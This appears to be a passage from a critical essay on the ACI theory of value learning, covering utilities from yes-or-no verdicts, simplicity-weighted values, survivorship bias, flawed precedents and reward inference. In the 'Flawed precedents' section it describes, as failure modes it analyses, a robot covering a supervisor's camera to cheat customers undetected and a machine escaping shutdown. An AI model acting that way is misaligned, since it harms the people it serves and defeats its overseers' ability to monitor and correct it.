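A driver who gets home safely and one who also stops to help an injured cyclist may both get a 1. Rolling through a stop sign on an empty road and killing a pedestrian both get a 0. Suppose one route carries a 2 per cent chance of rolling through a stop sign, and another carries a 1 per cent chance of killing someone. If nothing else can go wrong, the utilities are 0.98 and 0.99, so the agent takes the second route.

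The proof makes this worse by assuming that after one wrong step, every later mark is 0. A driver who has certainly run a red light then has a utility of 0 whatever happens next, and so has no reason to prefer pulling over to driving into a crowd. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the judge forgave the red light, the driver has a reason, but every later choice depends on that 1 per cent chance.

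Uncertainty about the judge can restore some degrees of wrongness. Suppose there are 100 equally likely judges, of whom 90 would forgive rolling through the stop sign and none would forgive killing someone. The utilities are then 0.9 and 0. This is the target theory again, with the judge's strictness as the uncertain target. But killing one person and killing ten both still have a utility of 0. The degrees also disappear as the agent learns more about its judge, and an agent that knows its judge perfectly can only tell right from wrong. If it finds out that its judge is one of the ten strict ones, for example, the utility of rolling through the stop sign falls to 0.

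Yes-or-no verdicts can contain more information if they concern risks. In *Subjective expected utility without preferences*, Denis Bouyssou and Thierry Marchant give conditions under which one can derive utilities and probabilities from judgements that acts are "attractive" or "unattractive". For example, a judge might accept a manoeuvre with up to a 10 per cent chance of scratching a bumper, but only up to a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. If the judge accepts any act whose expected loss is low enough, a death must be 10,000 times as bad as a scratch.

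Finding such limits requires knowing what the judge rejects as well as what the judge accepts, but a precedent contains only accepted acts. For example, a driver who never took more than a one in a million risk of killing someone cannot tell from that record whether the judge would have accepted a one in a thousand risk.

### Keeping weight and utility apart

Two other proposals use program length when they assign value, but they still treat value as something separate. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, proposed that one can read the weights of a universal prior as degrees of caring. On this view, all mathematically possible universes exist, and nobody needs to ask which one is real. People act as if simple universes were more probable because they care more about what happens in them. The value of an action is then

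$$\sum_i 2^{-K(i)}\,u_i$$

where $K(i)$ is the length of the shortest program for universe $i$, and $u_i$ is how good the action's results are there. Suppose an action has a value of 1 in a 10-bit universe and −5 in a 12-bit universe. The 10-bit universe has four times the weight, so the total is proportional to $4 - 5 = -1$, and the action is a bad one. The program lengths determine how much each universe counts but not what is good in it. A short program that produces nothing but misery would have a large weight and a very low utility. In *ACI#9: What is Intelligence*, where the probability of being right is simply the probability of coming next, a future that is easy to predict counts as right for that reason alone.

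It is hard to accept that simplicity should matter in this way. If one of two people with identical lives lived in a universe that took two more bits to describe, that person would count for only a quarter as much as the other. Changing the reference machine could reverse which of them counted for more.

Caspar Oesterheld applied the idea to utility functions instead of universes. In his formal version of preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, one infers an agent's preferences from its physical behaviour. Simpler utility functions start with more weight, and each gains or loses weight according to how well it explains what the agent does. One then values a possible world by taking the weighted average of the utility functions.

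Suppose two utility functions, 10 and 12 bits long, explain an agent's behaviour equally well, so a universal prior gives them normalised weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter function assigns a value of 5 to world A and 4 to world B, and the longer one assigns 0 to A and 10 to B. The weighted averages are 4 for A and $3.2 + 2 = 5.2$ for B. B is therefore better, although the shorter function ranks A first, and neither average depends on how probable the worlds are.

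Such an average needs a common scale. Multiplying the longer function by 1,000 would leave the preferences it describes unchanged, but that function would then determine almost every comparison. Pyinya's definition has the advantage that its probabilities already have a scale. But that scale comes from the judge's verdicts, so the result depends on who the judge is.

### Who chooses the right examples?

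In a comment on the post that introduced ACI, Roman Leventov argued that ACI removes AIXI's external rewards without an adequate replacement. A caretaker still has to decide what to teach the agent, when and how. If the caretaker is another AI system, it must also have learned what is right from somewhere, which starts an infinite regress. He also thought that ACI only looks back, and that the periods of human supervision it needs were a patch that would not scale to more capable systems.

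Leventov compared ACI with active inference, a theory of the brain in which agents act to make their observations match a model. An active inference agent has one probability distribution for what it expects and another for what it prefers to observe. Leventov objected that ACI mainly learns the first. Pyinya answered that an agent learns both at once from examples. If no animal in the record ever stayed in extreme cold, an agent will learn from that record to avoid cold.

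Pyinya replied to the regress that natural or artificial selection fills the caretaker's role, and that in AIXI the same role falls to whoever assigns the rewards. A later post on the ethics of ACI develops this reply. Anyone who builds a rational agent has to assign a reward or utility to every state it might reach, and Pyinya suggests that real examples may be more reliable than a reward or utility function.

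The comparison with AIXI is fair, but it shows only that both models leave the same question unanswered. Natural selection stops the regress, because a lineage can die out even if no one has a standard of right and wrong. The drawback is that "right" then means whatever led to survival.

Past survival is not very reliable evidence even of future survival. A commenter on the failed version objected that extinction has precedents too, which prompted Pyinya's point about surviving ancestors. But suppose that 1,024,000 lineages each take a gamble in every generation that wipes out half of them. After ten generations, about 1,000 are left, each with a record of ten successful gambles. A predictor given only such a record will predict another success, although the next gamble will wipe out half of the survivors.

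*ACI#9* calls survivorship bias "a feature, not a bug", because it excludes fatal behaviour from what the agent expects of itself. Pyinya adds that an agent can learn about death by watching others die. A lineage could estimate the odds of the gamble this way, but only if it had observed many others fail, since its own marks are all 1s.

A deeper objection is that selection may favour values for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct. For instance, people may care more about relatives than strangers because this helped to spread their genes. Philosophers call such arguments evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, on a wide range of views, nobody can solve the alignment problem without dealing with them. Given humanity's moral record, they also think that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe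 as prevent one. If so, replacing natural selection with human judges doesn't remove the problem.

### Flawed precedents

Human judges also make mistakes. Suppose the paperclip robot's operator sometimes gives customers too little change, and the supervisor doesn't notice and marks every sale as right. If $J$ stands for what is really right, this record is not a precedent and the theorem does not apply to it, but the agent cannot know this. If $J$ stands for what the supervisor approves, the record is a precedent, and giving too little change counts as right.

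Following the most probable continuation does filter out some mistakes, just as it left out the good driver's mirror checks. If the operator makes this mistake at random in 2 per cent of sales, the most probable continuation leaves it out. This works only for rare and irregular mistakes. If the operator always cheats tourists, a short rule describes the cheating, so the most probable continuation includes it.

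The two meanings of $J$ also lead to different choices when the agent can influence what the judge sees. Suppose the supervisor checks one sale in ten at random and marks a sale as wrong only after seeing the customer cheated. Cheating one customer then has a 90 per cent chance of being judged right, and if the robot first covers the camera, the chance rises to 100 per cent. An agent that has learned the strict rule, under which any departure from the precedent is wrong, would not cover the camera, but one that has worked out how its supervisor actually assigns marks would see nothing wrong with doing so.

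*ACI#5* admits that people can't fully control which actions become precedents. People switch off machines that do the wrong thing, but the environment also destroys machines that don't fit it, and an ACI agent learns from both without explicitly telling them apart. If a machine escapes when people try to switch it off, its behaviour is wrong in their judgement but right by the standard of natural selection, because the machine survived. Pyinya does not say which judgement should count, and concedes that there is no guarantee that people can coexist with AI systems whose values keep evolving.

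Pyinya also lists reasons why new precedents may conflict with old ones: the environment changes, the agent may extract the wrong values from its precedent, and what it predicts to be right may turn out to be wrong. *ACI#5* responds by updating the weights of different values with Bayes' theorem. This corrects a mistake only if a later mark reveals it, and a supervisor who never notices the missing change will never supply that mark.

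Even when every example is right, the examples may not determine what an agent should do in a new situation. In the post on ethics, Pyinya imagines a robot that learned to make paperclips while cooperating with people, and later becomes able to make them without people. A rational agent whose only goal is paperclips would then stop caring about people, but Pyinya argues that an ACI agent would keep the norms it learned. However, the examples fit both "cooperate with people" and "cooperate with people while it helps to make paperclips". The first is shorter to state, which supports Pyinya's claim, but the second may need few extra bits if the program already contains a planner that works out what helps to make paperclips.

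### Can an agent learn what its judge wants?

Pyinya cites Stuart Armstrong for the point that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result that suggests that this problem is general. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which represents how someone pursues what they want. A driver who always goes slowly may want to go slowly, or may want to go fast but always act against that wish.

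Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for short programs does not rule out the strange explanation. Adding a few instructions to the shortest program for the driver's behaviour turns it into an explanation in which the driver wants nothing and simply behaves that way. A few different instructions turn it into one in which the driver wants to do exactly what they did, including every mistake. Both are almost as short as any explanation can be. A sensible account, which separates the driver's wishes from their mistakes, may well be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one has to add assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that these assumptions cannot be learned from behaviour.

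Pyinya claims in the failed version that ACI avoids this result by turning value learning "upside down". Value learning treats people as imperfect rational agents and looks for the values behind their behaviour. ACI starts with the policy and treats a utility function as an approximate description of it. The claim is correct for an agent that only continues a policy, because it doesn't need to separate wishes from mistakes.

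The claim is weaker for the later definition, because the agent has to work out what its judge would accept. If the judge wants what the driver should want, the marks rule out the explanation that the driver wanted the opposite of what they did. But two rules that are short to state still fit every precedent. The lenient rule accepts everything and corresponds to a driver who wants nothing, while the strict rule accepts only the precedent's own pattern and corresponds to a driver who wants exactly what they did. Suppose that, once a program has described the driving, the strict rule takes 10 more bits and the judge's actual rule takes 40. The strict rule then has about a billion times as much weight, and no precedent that fits both rules can change this ratio.

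Pyinya mentions the worry that an agent without any assumption about rationality could imitate people but never outperform them, and leaves the answer for later posts. To outperform a driver who brakes late on wet roads, an agent has to know whether the late braking is a mistake or part of what made the driving right. If the judge gave the driver a 1 every time, the agent cannot tell which it is from the precedent.
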